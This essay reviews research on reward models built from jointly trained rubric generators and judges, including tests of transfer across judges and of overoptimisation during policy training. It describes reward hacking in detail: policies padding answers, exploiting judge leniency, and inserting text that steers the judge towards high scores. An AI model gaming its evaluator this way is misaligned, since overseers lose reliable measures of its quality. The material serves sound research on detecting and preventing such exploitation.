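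The low scores limit this evidence. About three quarters of Rubric-ARM's chat criteria match nothing in the expert rubric, and the unmatched criteria may be useful additions, padding or phrases that have a special effect on its judge. Comparing the wording of criteria also can't reveal a change in how the judge applies them.

### Rubric-ARM as a baseline for EvoLM

Li and colleagues compared Rubric-ARM with EvoLM, which trains a generator and a policy against a frozen Qwen3-1.7B judge. The policy row shows the average over twelve benchmarks.

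| | Prompted Qwen3-8B | Rubric-ARM | EvoLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 26.2 | 56.1 | 46.0 |
| JudgeBench | 36.6 | 51.5 | 44.4 |
| Policy trained on the scores | 67.5 | 67.5 | 69.3 |

Rubric-ARM scores about ten points higher than EvoLM at ranking held-out answers on RewardBench 2, but the policy trained with it does no better than one trained with prompted rubrics. The set-up doesn't isolate the effect of the rubrics, so this result doesn't establish that the reward model's ranking accuracy fails to carry over to a new setting.

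According to their appendix, Li and colleagues froze Xu and colleagues' released Rubric-ARM generator and judge and trained only the policy. The policy result therefore doesn't test Rubric-ARM's rubrics with a different judge. If Rubric-ARM's ranking scores come from the same pair, its judge had 8 billion parameters and EvoLM's had 1.7 billion. EvoLM's rubrics reach 62.4% on RewardBench 2 and 63.4% on JudgeBench with an untrained Qwen3-8B judge, so the size of the judge could explain all of Rubric-ARM's lead.

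The judge may also have scored answers differently. Xu and colleagues trained it to compare two answers, but the cost estimates for EvoLM's baselines list one score per answer for Rubric-ARM. Rubric-ARM's accuracy on the Focus section of RewardBench 2 was 66.1%, far below the 89.4% in the original paper, which suggests that the adaptation or the way the test was scored made a large difference.

EvoLM's 1.8-point advantage over Rubric-ARM as a source of policy rewards comes mostly from code. The policy trained with EvoLM's rewards scores 7.8 points higher on HumanEval+ and 6.2 points higher on MBPP+, which together account for nearly two thirds of the total difference. It also scores 6.3 points higher on AlpacaEval, the suite's test of open-ended answers, so the advantage isn't confined to tasks with checkable solutions.

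### Changing EvoLM's judge

In another experiment in the same paper, Li and colleagues did change the judge. They froze EvoLM's trained generator and gave its rubrics to three judges that had played no part in its training. For comparison, they also gave each judge rubrics from an untrained Qwen3-8B. Each cell in the table gives accuracy with the untrained model's rubrics, then with the trained generator's.

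The Ties section of RewardBench 2 contains questions with several correct answers. It had an unusually large effect, so the third column gives the average of the other five sections.

| Judge | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench 2 without Ties | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (used in training) | 26.2 → 46.0 | 29.5 → 43.9 | 36.6 → 44.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.7 → 62.4 | 43.6 → 58.4 | 49.3 → 63.4 |
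| OLMo-3-7B | 40.5 → 43.9 | 42.1 → 41.2 | 37.9 → 40.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.1 → 28.7 | 29.3 → 30.0 | 22.2 → 35.8 |

The gains carry over fully to the larger Qwen judge, Qwen3-8B. EvoLM's rubrics work slightly better with this judge than rubrics from a generator trained against it, which scored 59.5% on RewardBench 2 and 60.4% on JudgeBench. So within one model family, the generator doesn't seem to depend on the particular judge it was trained with.

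The gains on RewardBench 2 nearly disappear with judges outside the Qwen family. OLMo's overall gain of 3.4 points comes entirely from the Ties section, and its average on the other sections falls by 0.9. Mistral loses 1.4 points overall but gains 0.8 when Ties is excluded. Mistral's larger gain on JudgeBench is hard to interpret because both scores are well below the 50% expected from guessing. Many errors may be ties, and the trained rubrics could raise accuracy by producing fewer ties.

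OLMo may be the weaker judge, but that doesn't fully explain its small gains. With the untrained model's rubrics, it scored well below Qwen3-8B on JudgeBench but about the same on RewardBench 2. The difference in their gains is more puzzling on the maths section of RewardBench 2. EvoLM's generator often writes the expected answer into a maths criterion, which should help any judge that can compare a response's answer with it. Accuracy there rose from 51.5% to 74.3% with Qwen3-8B but fell from 57.7% to 54.0% with OLMo.

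One explanation is that training favoured phrasing or scoring levels that Qwen models handle well. Only the generator would have adapted in this way, since EvoLM's judge is frozen. Another explanation is that OLMo has trouble with the trained generator's longer criteria, whatever their wording. Li and colleagues conclude that developers can use the generator with different judges without retraining it. Their results support this for larger Qwen models, but provide little support for it in other model families.

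### Training against five judges

A generator that has to satisfy several judges should have less reason to adopt one judge's habits. Li and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and small models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each judge scored the better and the worse answer under a rubric, and the generator earned one of three rewards:

- Margin: 0.7·m + 0.3·F
- Margin and agreement: 0.5·m + 0.3·F + 0.2·κ
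- Votes and agreement: v − (1 − κ)

Here m is the better answer's average lead across the judges, F is 1 for a valid format and 0 otherwise, and v is the share of judges that score the better answer higher. κ is Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, with negative values set to zero.

The table gives accuracy on RewardBench 2, then on JudgeBench.

| Judge | Prompted | One training judge | Margin | Margin and agreement | Votes and agreement |
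|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 / 36.6 | 46.0 / 44.4 | 46.2 / 49.3 | 45.1 / 45.7 | 45.7 / 50.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.7 / 49.3 | 62.4 / 63.4 | 61.2 / 62.6 | 61.9 / 66.1 | 63.5 / 63.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 40.5 / 37.9 | 43.9 / 40.2 | 38.3 / 38.0 | 39.5 / 31.1 | 45.1 / 46.2 |

The multi-judge generators beat the single-judge generator in only 8 of 18 comparisons, although Li and colleagues write that all of them consistently beat both it and prompting. With OLMo, both margin-based versions do worse than the single-judge generator on both tests, and worse than prompting on RewardBench 2. Only the reward based on votes and agreement helps OLMo, by 1.2 points on RewardBench 2 and 6.0 on JudgeBench.

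The paper also describes all three of these judges as absent from the training mix, but Qwen3-1.7B was one of the five models in it. The mix also included smaller models from the same families as the other two. Mistral, the only judge from a family outside the mix, wasn't tested in this experiment, so the results can't show whether training with a variety of judges helps with a judge from an unfamiliar family.

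Rewarding agreement could also teach the generator to exploit a mistake that all the judges share. Suppose the program calculates κ separately for each pair and counts a unanimous vote as 1. Fleiss's formula gives a negative value for any split vote on a single pair, so κ becomes 0. Under the third reward, a rubric that leads four of five judges to the right answer then gets a lower reward (0.8 − 1 = −0.2) than one that leads all five to the wrong answer (0 − 0 = 0).

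Using more judges didn't improve policies either. Policies trained with the five-judge generators, including two that combined the judges by averaging or majority vote, scored between 66.2 and 67.7, compared with 69.3 for the single-judge version. Li and colleagues suggest that the judges use their scales differently, so combining their scores makes the reward less precise.

### Other generators and judges

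Some other trained rubrics transfer better between model families. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter rubric generator and a separate frozen judge, normally Qwen3-30B-A3B, that applies the rubrics. The trained generator's rubrics worked better than those from prompted Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with every replacement judge, including Llama-3.1-8B. A Qwen generator trained with a Qwen judge can therefore also help a judge from another model family.

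*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) instead learns a reusable bank of rubrics, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. With the bank frozen, accuracy on RubricBench averaged 80.6% across that judge and four others, compared with 57.3% when the judges wrote their own rubrics. The replacement judges included GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models. They were mostly more capable than the small judges in EvoLM's test, which may have made transfer easier.

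*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reverses the experiment by fixing the judge and changing the rubric writer. On a test of human image preferences, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.9% without a rubric, 77.5% with rubrics from Qwen3-VL-8B, 78.3% with GPT-5's and 79.2% with its own. Qwen's rubrics therefore gave about half the improvement that Gemini's own did, and GPT-5's about three quarters. Gemini's rubrics may simply be better, so the remaining difference doesn't measure co-adaptation.

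All three experiments kept the judge frozen while the rubrics were learned or written. These experiments can show whether rubrics are too closely fitted to one judge, but not whether they rely on a convention that the rubric generator and judge developed while training together.

### How much of the gain could belong to the pair?

Let G₀ be the generator after the warm-up and G₁ the same generator after joint training. J₁ is the jointly trained judge, K is an outside judge, and A is a pair's accuracy. The part of the rubrics' benefit that is specific to the original partner is

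[A(G₁, J₁) − A(G₀, J₁)] − [A(G₁, K) − A(G₀, K)]

Suppose the new rubrics raise the trained judge's accuracy from 71% to 75% and the outside judge's from 68% to 71%. The trained judge gains four points and the outside judge gains three, so one point of the trained judge's gain is specific to its pairing with the rubric generator.

For Rubric-ARM, the tests with GPT-4.1-mini approximate the second bracket, with Rubric-RM standing in for G₀. The first bracket requires the trained judge's accuracy with the older rubrics, which nobody seems to have reported. Rubric-ARM's 5.5-point lead on Chat Hard with its own judge can't be used instead, because it also includes the improvement in the judge. The lead of 3.4 to 6.4 points that remains with GPT-4.1-mini makes it very unlikely that the rubrics help only the judge they were trained with, but a partner-specific effect of a point or two would be too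 small to distinguish from noise.

A positive result from this formula could be misleading, because a strong outside judge may already check the criteria in the new rubrics and so gain less from them, even if it reads them correctly. Testing several outside judges about as capable as J₁ would help rule this out.

Giving the jointly trained judge human-written rubrics instead of its generator's would test whether it has adapted to the generator's phrasing. If it has, it should benefit less from the human-written rubrics than its warm-up version does. The tests of Rubric-ARM's generator with GPT-4.1-mini can't detect this because they don't use Rubric-ARM's judge.

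Changing the judge also can't rule out a bias that both judges share. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* proposes changing the answers instead. Its test edits answers to pass or fail criteria in a generated rubric, then checks whether their scores under an expert rubric change too. For all three models tested, edits that made answers worse under one rubric usually lowered their scores under the other, but edits that made answers better under one had little effect on their scores under the other. A rubric can therefore help many judges reject poor answers without being a good guide to writing better ones.

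## What happens when a model is trained on the pair's scores?

A preference test gives the rubric generator and the judge a fixed set of answers to rank. A policy in training keeps writing new answers, and each update makes the ones that scored well more likely. An error that affects one answer in a hundred barely changes preference accuracy, but a policy can learn to trigger it in every answer. The result is overoptimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while answer quality levels off or falls.

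Jiang et al. and Xu et al. each ran a test that could have revealed overoptimisation. Neither found any, but both tests put only mild pressure on the reward model.

### Picking the best of N answers

In best-of-N selection, a fixed policy writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks one. Jiang and colleagues used this method to compare Rubric-Arrow with Rubric-RM and with Skywork, a reward model that outputs a single number. They took 100 WildBench prompts from the instruction-following and chat categories, and a frontier language model scored the chosen answers with the dataset's own rubrics as a stand-in for true quality. The quality of the answers chosen by Rubric-RM and Skywork began to fall after N = 8, while Rubric-Arrow's choices stayed close to the best available answer.

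Random scoring errors alone wouldn't cause such a fall. Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The top-scoring answer then has

expected quality = mₙ / √2

where mₙ is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. Expected quality rises from 1.0 standard deviations above average at N = 8 to 1.2 at N = 16 and 1.5 at N = 32. It falls only if poor answers are overrepresented among the very highest scores. If the decline is real, it therefore points to flaws in Rubric-RM and Skywork that a policy could learn to exploit.

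Rubric-Arrow's result is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of joint training. Jiang and colleagues don't discuss how their warm-up models did on this test. Rubric-RM also compares answers in pairs, so it needs a series of comparisons to choose among many answers, and errors can accumulate. The oracle is itself a language model applying a rubric, so it may share some of Rubric-Arrow's preferences.

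Best-of-N is mild because the reward model can only choose among answers that the policy already writes. If one answer in 10,000 exploits a flaw, a sample of 16 will contain such an answer only 0.16% of the time. The divergence between the chosen answers and the policy's ordinary ones is also at most

ln N − (N − 1)/N

which is 1.2 for N = 8 and 1.8 for N = 16. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, because it changes the policy itself.

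### Three rounds of DPO

Xu and colleagues ran three rounds of iterated DPO with Rubric-ARM, keeping only the pairs on which the judge reached the same verdict in both answer orders. The policy's average score rose in every round.

Some individual scores fell between one round of DPO and iterated DPO. The Rubric-ARM policy's style-corrected Arena-Hard score went from 59.5 to 58.9, and the Rubric-Arrow policy's score on the IFBench test for policies went from 37.4 to 36.7. Changes this small could be noise. More importantly, iterated DPO also helped policies trained with Rubric-RM, whose generator and judge were trained separately, so these results aren't evidence that joint training makes a reward harder to exploit.

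Three rounds may also be too few for a rare feature to spread. In a hypothetical example, one answer in 10,000 has a feature that the judge wrongly rewards, and each update multiplies the odds of that feature by 1.05. The feature takes about 144 updates to reach 10% of answers, but only another 90 to reach 90%. A policy can therefore show little sign of a problem for many updates and then change quickly.

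Online GRPO is the harder test because the policy keeps sampling responses and learning from their scores. Both teams report good final benchmark scores from it, but neither appears to track the reward model's scores against an outside judge's during training, which would reveal overoptimisation. The one warning sign is Liu and Wang's retest, in which the policy scored slightly lower after GRPO with Rubric-ARM than before it.

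### Separating judge error from rubric error

Evidence on stronger pressure comes from rubric systems without joint training. A score can exceed an answer's real quality because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric asks for the wrong things:

score − quality = (score − strong judges' score with the same rubric) + (strong judges' score − quality)

The first bracket is judge error and the second is rubric error. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured both in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with a fixed, model-written rubric. GPT-4o-mini was the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B was the strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 provided the reference verdicts but was not used in training.

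On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both domains. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the judge had newly begun to give credit and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

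With the weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Some of the initial rate may come from the judge's inconsistency, because a verdict that flips at random can also count as a new credit. The increase is better evidence that the policy was learning to exploit the judge. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, followed the same pattern in medicine.

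With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. HealthBench scores also favoured the strong judge. The medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 at the end of training and was still improving.

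The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but both judges made the same kinds in similar proportions. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated an implied point as stated, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific claim. This mix barely changed during training, so the policies mostly triggered existing weaknesses more often.

### What the rubric leaves out

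A stronger judge didn't remove the rubric error. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them.

On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The panel preferred the shorter original answers even though language-model judges often favour longer ones. Its quality judgements still come from models, though, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once.

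They attribute this to rubrics that mostly reward adding things. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the rubric weight went to criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% went to criteria that check correctness or penalise unwanted content. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

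These figures are correlations, and no experiment here varied the balance of criteria to test the explanation. With the weak judge, overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. With the strong judge, it fell by 0.95 and 0.31. Judge error therefore accounts for much of the loss, but not all of it.

Jointly trained generators could have the same imbalance. All six criteria in Rubric-ARM's thumb-war rubric describe a quality the answer should have, and none penalises padding or digression. This is one example, and a count across many prompts would show whether it is typical.

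### Accuracy doesn't predict resistance to exploitation

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether better-trained judges solve the problem. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the "gold" judge, whose scores from 0 to 9 defined answer quality in the experiment. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores, then trained policies with GRPO against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps.

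Some judges gave a score without writing any reasoning. These had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and policies exploited them at every size. Most policies reached the maximum score from their training judge, while the gold judge's scores rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the decline but didn't prevent it, and neither did a penalty on moving away from the starting policy.

Giving the judge good rubrics didn't stop policies from exploiting it either. The gold judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, and a 14-billion-parameter judge received these rubrics both in training and when scoring the policy. Its agreement with the gold judge rose from 87.8 to 89.7, on a scale where 100 is perfect, but policies still exploited it. This matters for joint training because it shows that a judge trained to use good rubrics can be accurate on fixed answers and still fail as a reward. However,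 unlike the judges in Rubric-ARM and Rubric-Arrow, this judge didn't explain its verdict on each criterion.

Judges that wrote out their reasoning gave a different result. They were trained first to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and then with GRPO. Policies trained against them earned high scores from the gold judge as well, but did so with answers that avoided the user's task and included text that steered the judge towards a high score. Liu, Yu and colleagues found this strategy in all 100 outputs they inspected from one policy. Several changes they made to the gold judge's instructions failed to stop it.

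The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. The policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.6% on Arena-Hard's creative-writing section. Judging answers in pairs did not prevent this, since a policy trained against a pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8%. During training, scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, much as in the invented example of a rare habit spreading.

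| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | What happened to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Gold score rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with gold rubrics | 89.7 | Gold score rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 85.1 | High scores only from its own judge |
| 4B, reasoning imitated from the gold judge, then GRPO | 85.9 | High gold score, obtained by fooling the gold judge |

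The two 4B judges differ by less than a point in agreement, but training on their scores produced very different policies. A gain of four or five points in preference accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how a reward model will behave when a policy is trained against it. Checking the policy with an outside judge is no guarantee either, because the policy can exploit a weakness that several judges share.

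It is unclear which row best describes Rubric-ARM. Its judge writes explanations and learned to do so by imitation before GRPO, but from a different teacher and on a different task. Its published results show no sign of this kind of exploitation. The policies also improved on IFEval, where programs check whether responses follow the instructions, so fooling a judge can't raise the score.

### One rubric, five judges

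In *Judging the Judges* (October 2026), Liu, Harrington and colleagues kept the rubrics fixed and changed only the training judge. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the medical and science rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues. Each judge read the whole rubric and returned a single rating.

Training raised the policy's HealthBench score from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on which of five judges was used. The gap between the best and worst judges was slightly larger than the gain with the worst judge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with known answers, scores ranged from 0.345 to 0.406.

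Training with GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, produced the highest HealthBench score. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, but the rankings stayed similar when GLM-5.3-Flash regraded them. The two experiments used different policies, rubrics and scoring methods, so their results don't directly contradict each other. They suggest that a judge's agreement with experts or stronger models isn't enough to predict how useful it will be in training.

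Several judges also encouraged long answers. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B hit a limit of about 4,000 characters on 97.0% of prompts, compared with 4.2% before training. Under that limit it scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266, though it reached 0.322 when it had room to finish. GPT-OSS-120B had agreed with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel on 92% of criteria, so a judge can apply criteria accurately and still reward length.

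With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a direct penalty on length cut the average answer from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and raised the score from 0.296 to 0.314. Rubric-Arrow's brevity bonus, by contrast, shortens the rubric and doesn't limit the length of the policy's answers. Combining two judges also helped, but only after training excluded the answers on which they strongly disagreed.

### Rubrics that reward unsupported answers

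A generator can also write a wrong criterion. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for such criteria using questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. An honest response has to acknowledge that the evidence is insufficient, even if the user demands a definite conclusion.

One question asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence included no prevention trials and did not give this probability. The generated rubric gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%, treating a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect. An answer that gave this figure scored 100 out of 100, while an honest one scored 36.

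In the full test, a generator writes a rubric from the question and the evidence. An attacker model reads the rubric and writes an answer to maximise the score. A judge then applies the rubric to the attacker's answer and to an honest one, and a checking model checks the attacker's answer against a prepared list of permitted and prohibited claims. The rubric fails if the attacker's answer breaks those rules and still scores at least as high as the honest one.

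Across 150 tasks, rubrics from 11 generators failed 8% to 26% of the time. On 45 especially hard tasks, they failed 36% to 98% of the time, while rubrics based on the prepared rules never failed. The tasks can therefore be graded properly, and most of the problem lies in the generated criteria. Adding an instruction to reward faithful use of evidence lowered the failure rate of the best generator, Opus 5, on the hard tasks from 36% to 22%.

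The failure rates depend heavily on the checking model. With the same 45 rubrics, answers and judge scores, three checkers gave rates of 33%, 76% and 67%. The attacker also had an advantage over an ordinary policy because it could see the rubric. But a policy in training gets far more attempts and can learn from each score.

Qin and colleagues didn't test a jointly trained generator. Preference training might teach such a generator to reward honest uncertainty over confident answers, or the reverse, depending on which the labels favour.

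### Which errors does a policy find?

A flaw in the reward does little harm if the policy never learns to exploit it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that adds known biases to a judge and trains policies against it. According to *Checking the Checkers*, policies exploited six of eight biases, after 68 to 478 steps. They took longer to exploit biases that were less closely tied to the task.

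The same review describes an arithmetic experiment in which the loss of accuracy depended on the product of how often the policy initially produced the rewarded feature and how much extra reward that feature earned. The policy didn't exploit a false reward that appeared only half the time. A rare but consistent flaw can therefore do more harm than frequent random mistakes, even though the random mistakes would lower preference accuracy more.

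Joint training makes the rubric generator and judge behave more consistently. If this removes random errors, the policy learns from a clearer signal, but the policy is also rewarded more reliably for exploiting any systematic error that remains.

### Which errors could joint training reduce?

| Error | Could joint training reduce it? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet | Partly | The judge loses reward only if the error affects the ranking |
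| The rubric omits a flaw | Partly | The training pairs have to contain that flaw |
| The labels favour a flaw | No | Training can reinforce the bias |
| The policy writes text unlike anything in the training pairs | Unlikely | The judge gets no practice on such text |

Judge error is the most promising target for joint training, because the judge often loses reward when it misapplies a criterion. But if it wrongly credits both answers, their ranking may not change, and then its reward doesn't change either. A policy later trained on the pair's scores can exploit that leniency by replacing the required content with whatever the judge accepts. No published test seems to compare errors on individual criteria before and after joint training.

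Joint training can also teach the generator to include a missing criterion, if the flaw that the criterion penalizes helps to explain the labels. If padded answers often lose, rubrics that reward concision will earn the generator more reward. But the preference pairs are collected before the policy is trained, when a flaw may still be rare. A flaw that misleads the reward model on one pair in 200 lowers its accuracy by at most half a percentage point, so the generator gains little from adding a criterion for it. Once the policy learns to exploit the flaw, most of its answers may contain it.

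Joint training on a fixed dataset therefore prepares the rubric generator and judge poorly for the policy's later behaviour. New preference pairs made from the policy's own answers would help, but their labels need to come from people or another source that the policy can't influence. If the current judge labelled them, its errors would become training data.

### Anchoring new rubrics to expert ones

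Several proposed remedies change the rubrics as the policy improves. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a rubric generator and a policy together, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as a frozen judge. At each step the policy writes several answers, the generator writes several rubrics, and the judge scores every answer against every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score across the rubrics, so a flaw in any one rubric affects the reward less.

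The generator's reward has four equally weighted parts. A rubric earns more reward for separating the answers, covering different qualities, resembling an expert rubric for the same prompt, and helping the policy revise its answers. The expert rubric also determines whether a revision counts as an improvement, so two of the four parts depend on it.

Ding and colleagues also trained a version without expert rubrics. They dropped the reward for resemblance and scored each revision with the generated rubric. The generator could then earn reward by writing criteria that a revised answer easily meets, even if the answer had not improved. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, including those for a policy trained directly on fixed expert rubrics.

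| Test | Original model | After warm-up | Fixed expert rubrics | EvoRubrics, anchored | EvoRubrics, no anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 22.5 | 23.8 | 27.8 | 36.6 | 34.0 |
| RaR-Medicine | 56.0 | 45.7 | 42.2 | 60.5 | 41.7 |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 7.82 | 7.50 | 6.04 | 7.74 | 6.55 |
| FollowBench | 47.8 | 38.8 | 32.5 | 53.9 | 34.5 |

Both versions were trained on HealthBench prompts and improved on that benchmark. On the other three tests, the policy trained without the anchor scored below the original model. Much of that drop came from the supervised warm-up, and reinforcement learning without the anchor lowered the scores further. Reinforcement learning with the anchor reversed most or all of the drop from the warm-up.

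Training on fixed expert rubrics also lowered the three scores, so the benefit seems to come from combining an expert reference with rubrics that change. But each result comes from a single run, and removing the anchor changed two parts of the reward at once, so the size of the anchor's effect is uncertain.

The anchored and unanchored generators had similar preference accuracy on RubricBench (51.9% and 51.0%), but the policies trained with them differed by 19 points on FollowBench. A developer who looked only at the reward model's accuracy could easily have chosen the wrong version.

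The idea carries over fairly well to joint training. A developer could add a reward for resembling expert rubrics to the generator phase of Rubric-ARM, at least for prompts that have them. This would discourage strange or irrelevant criteria. It wouldn't stop the judge from changing how it applies ordinary words, so the judge would also need training on expert rubrics with reliable verdicts on their criteria.

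### A frozen checker of criteria

*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a checker instead of an expert reference for each new rubric. It is a separate system from EvoRubrics, despite the similar name. One model writes both the answers and the rubrics. The checker, a frozen copy of that model's initial version, rejects criteria with factual or logical errors, unsupported requirements or redundant content. A frozen GPT-OSS-120B then scores the answers on the remaining criteria.

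The generator earns more reward when its criteria pass the check and separate the current answers. It also earns reward for agreement with the other rubrics written for the same prompt:

agreement = correlation(scores under this rubric, average scores under the others)

A separate memory stores useful criteria for later and retires those that every answer already satisfies. Part of the policy's reward always comes from a fixed base rubric rather than the new criteria.

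Across five medical, writing and science benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 56.3 when trained on the pair's scores, compared with 52.9 with fixed rubrics and 53.2 with changing rubrics from an untrained generator of the same size. The 14-billion-parameter policy averaged 61.1 with the pair's scores and 59.1 with either alternative. These results are means over three training runs, scored by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not part of the training system, so they are stronger evidence than a single run scored by the training judge.

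The checker is only one part of the system that the averages measure. In an ablation, Guan and colleagues kept the checker, the memory and the frozen judge but stopped training the model directly on its rubric-writing reward. Scores fell by 3.6 points on HealthBench and by 3.8 on LLMEval-Med, another medical test. Learning to write rubrics therefore improves scores beyond what screening alone achieves.

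A frozen checker could help in joint training because it can't drift with the judge. The warm-up generator, or a stronger outside model, could serve as the checker and reject faulty criteria before the judge receives them. But a copy of the initial model will miss many of the same faults as the models trained from it. The checker also reads only the criteria, so it can't detect when the judge applies a sound criterion badly. The reward for agreement can also miss shared errors, because rubrics with the same bias will agree.

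### Attacking and repairing rubrics before training

RubricArmor, from Yang and colleagues, searches a rubric for weaknesses and repairs them before a policy trains on it. Roy and colleagues' attacks on individual criteria work on the same principle. This approach suits rubrics that a developer writes once and reuses. Rubric-ARM and Rubric-Arrow generate a new rubric for each prompt, so the attack and repair would have to be repeated for every rubric.

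Attacks could instead supply training data. An attacker would write an answer that the current generator and judge overrate, and a trusted source would label an honest answer as better. Adding these two answers to the next round's data would train both models to correct the error. This would address the gap between fixed preference data and the answers a policy produces later, but nobody appears to have tried it with Rubric-ARM or Rubric-Arrow.

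There is some evidence that fine-tuning a judge on inputs known to fool it could help. In *Checking the Checkers*, this reduced the average number of false positives during GRPO from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight of the training collapses that had occurred without it. A new search still found inputs that fooled the improved judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time, so one round of fine-tuning isn't enough, particularly if the judge continues to change.

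### Removing criteria at random

Rubric Dropout, another 2026 method, randomly removes criteria while the policy trains. A policy that depends on one faulty criterion then earns nothing from it whenever that criterion is absent. The limits of the idea follow from the arithmetic. If each criterion stays with probability q and the score is a simple weighted sum, then

expected score = q × full score

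The expected scores still rank the answers in the same order, so satisfying a faulty criterion still raises the reward on average. Any benefit must come from the added randomness or from how GRPO rescales the rewards in each group. Removing criteria also can't add one that the generator left out.

Randomly removing rubric criteria during joint training might teach the judge to rely less on any single phrase, because it would sometimes have to reproduce the label from an incomplete rubric. But the judge might also learn to ignore the rubric. It would be safer to remove criteria only during policy training, with the generator and judge both frozen.

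### Stopping before quality falls

If a flaw can't be removed, a developer can try to stop training before the policy exploits it too much. The training judge's score is a poor guide to when to stop. In Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-judge runs, that score was still at or near its maximum at the end of training, long after the panel's score had peaked.

They propose a signal called the self-internalisation gap, which needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers while it can see the rubric, and a program then calculates how likely those answers would be without it:

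gap = average per token of [ log P(answer | prompt) − log P(answer | prompt, rubric) ]

The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy's writing without the rubric becomes more like its writing with the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other.

This could work for a policy trained on Rubric-ARM's or Rubric-Arrow's scores, since it requires only the policy and the generated rubric. It would help detect judge error but would be much less useful for detecting rubric error, because a policy that fully absorbs a bad rubric will also have a small gap. Checks that don't use the rubric are still needed, preferably by people who can recognise a padded or misleading answer.

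### An outside validator

RLAC, short for reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic, adds an outside validator to the training loop. A critic model names the requirement that an answer is most likely to fail, such as the accuracy of a factual claim or a program's handling of an untested case, and the validator checks whether the answer meets it. The result trains both the critic and the policy, so the critic can't earn reward merely by persuading another model that it has found a fault.

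Of these remedies, the validator comes closest to correcting two models that learn together, because it remains independent of both. It works where a reliable check exists, as for facts and code. In an essay or a short story, it could check length, required words and factual claims, but people would have to judge whether the writing is good.

Occasional checks may not be enough. *Checking the Checkers* describes another experiment, in which training alternated between a flawed reward and a trusted one. Using the trusted reward every ten steps made an otherwise permanent plateau temporary, but preventing a complete collapse required using it every two steps. Even then, the policy kept producing the feature that the flawed reward favoured.
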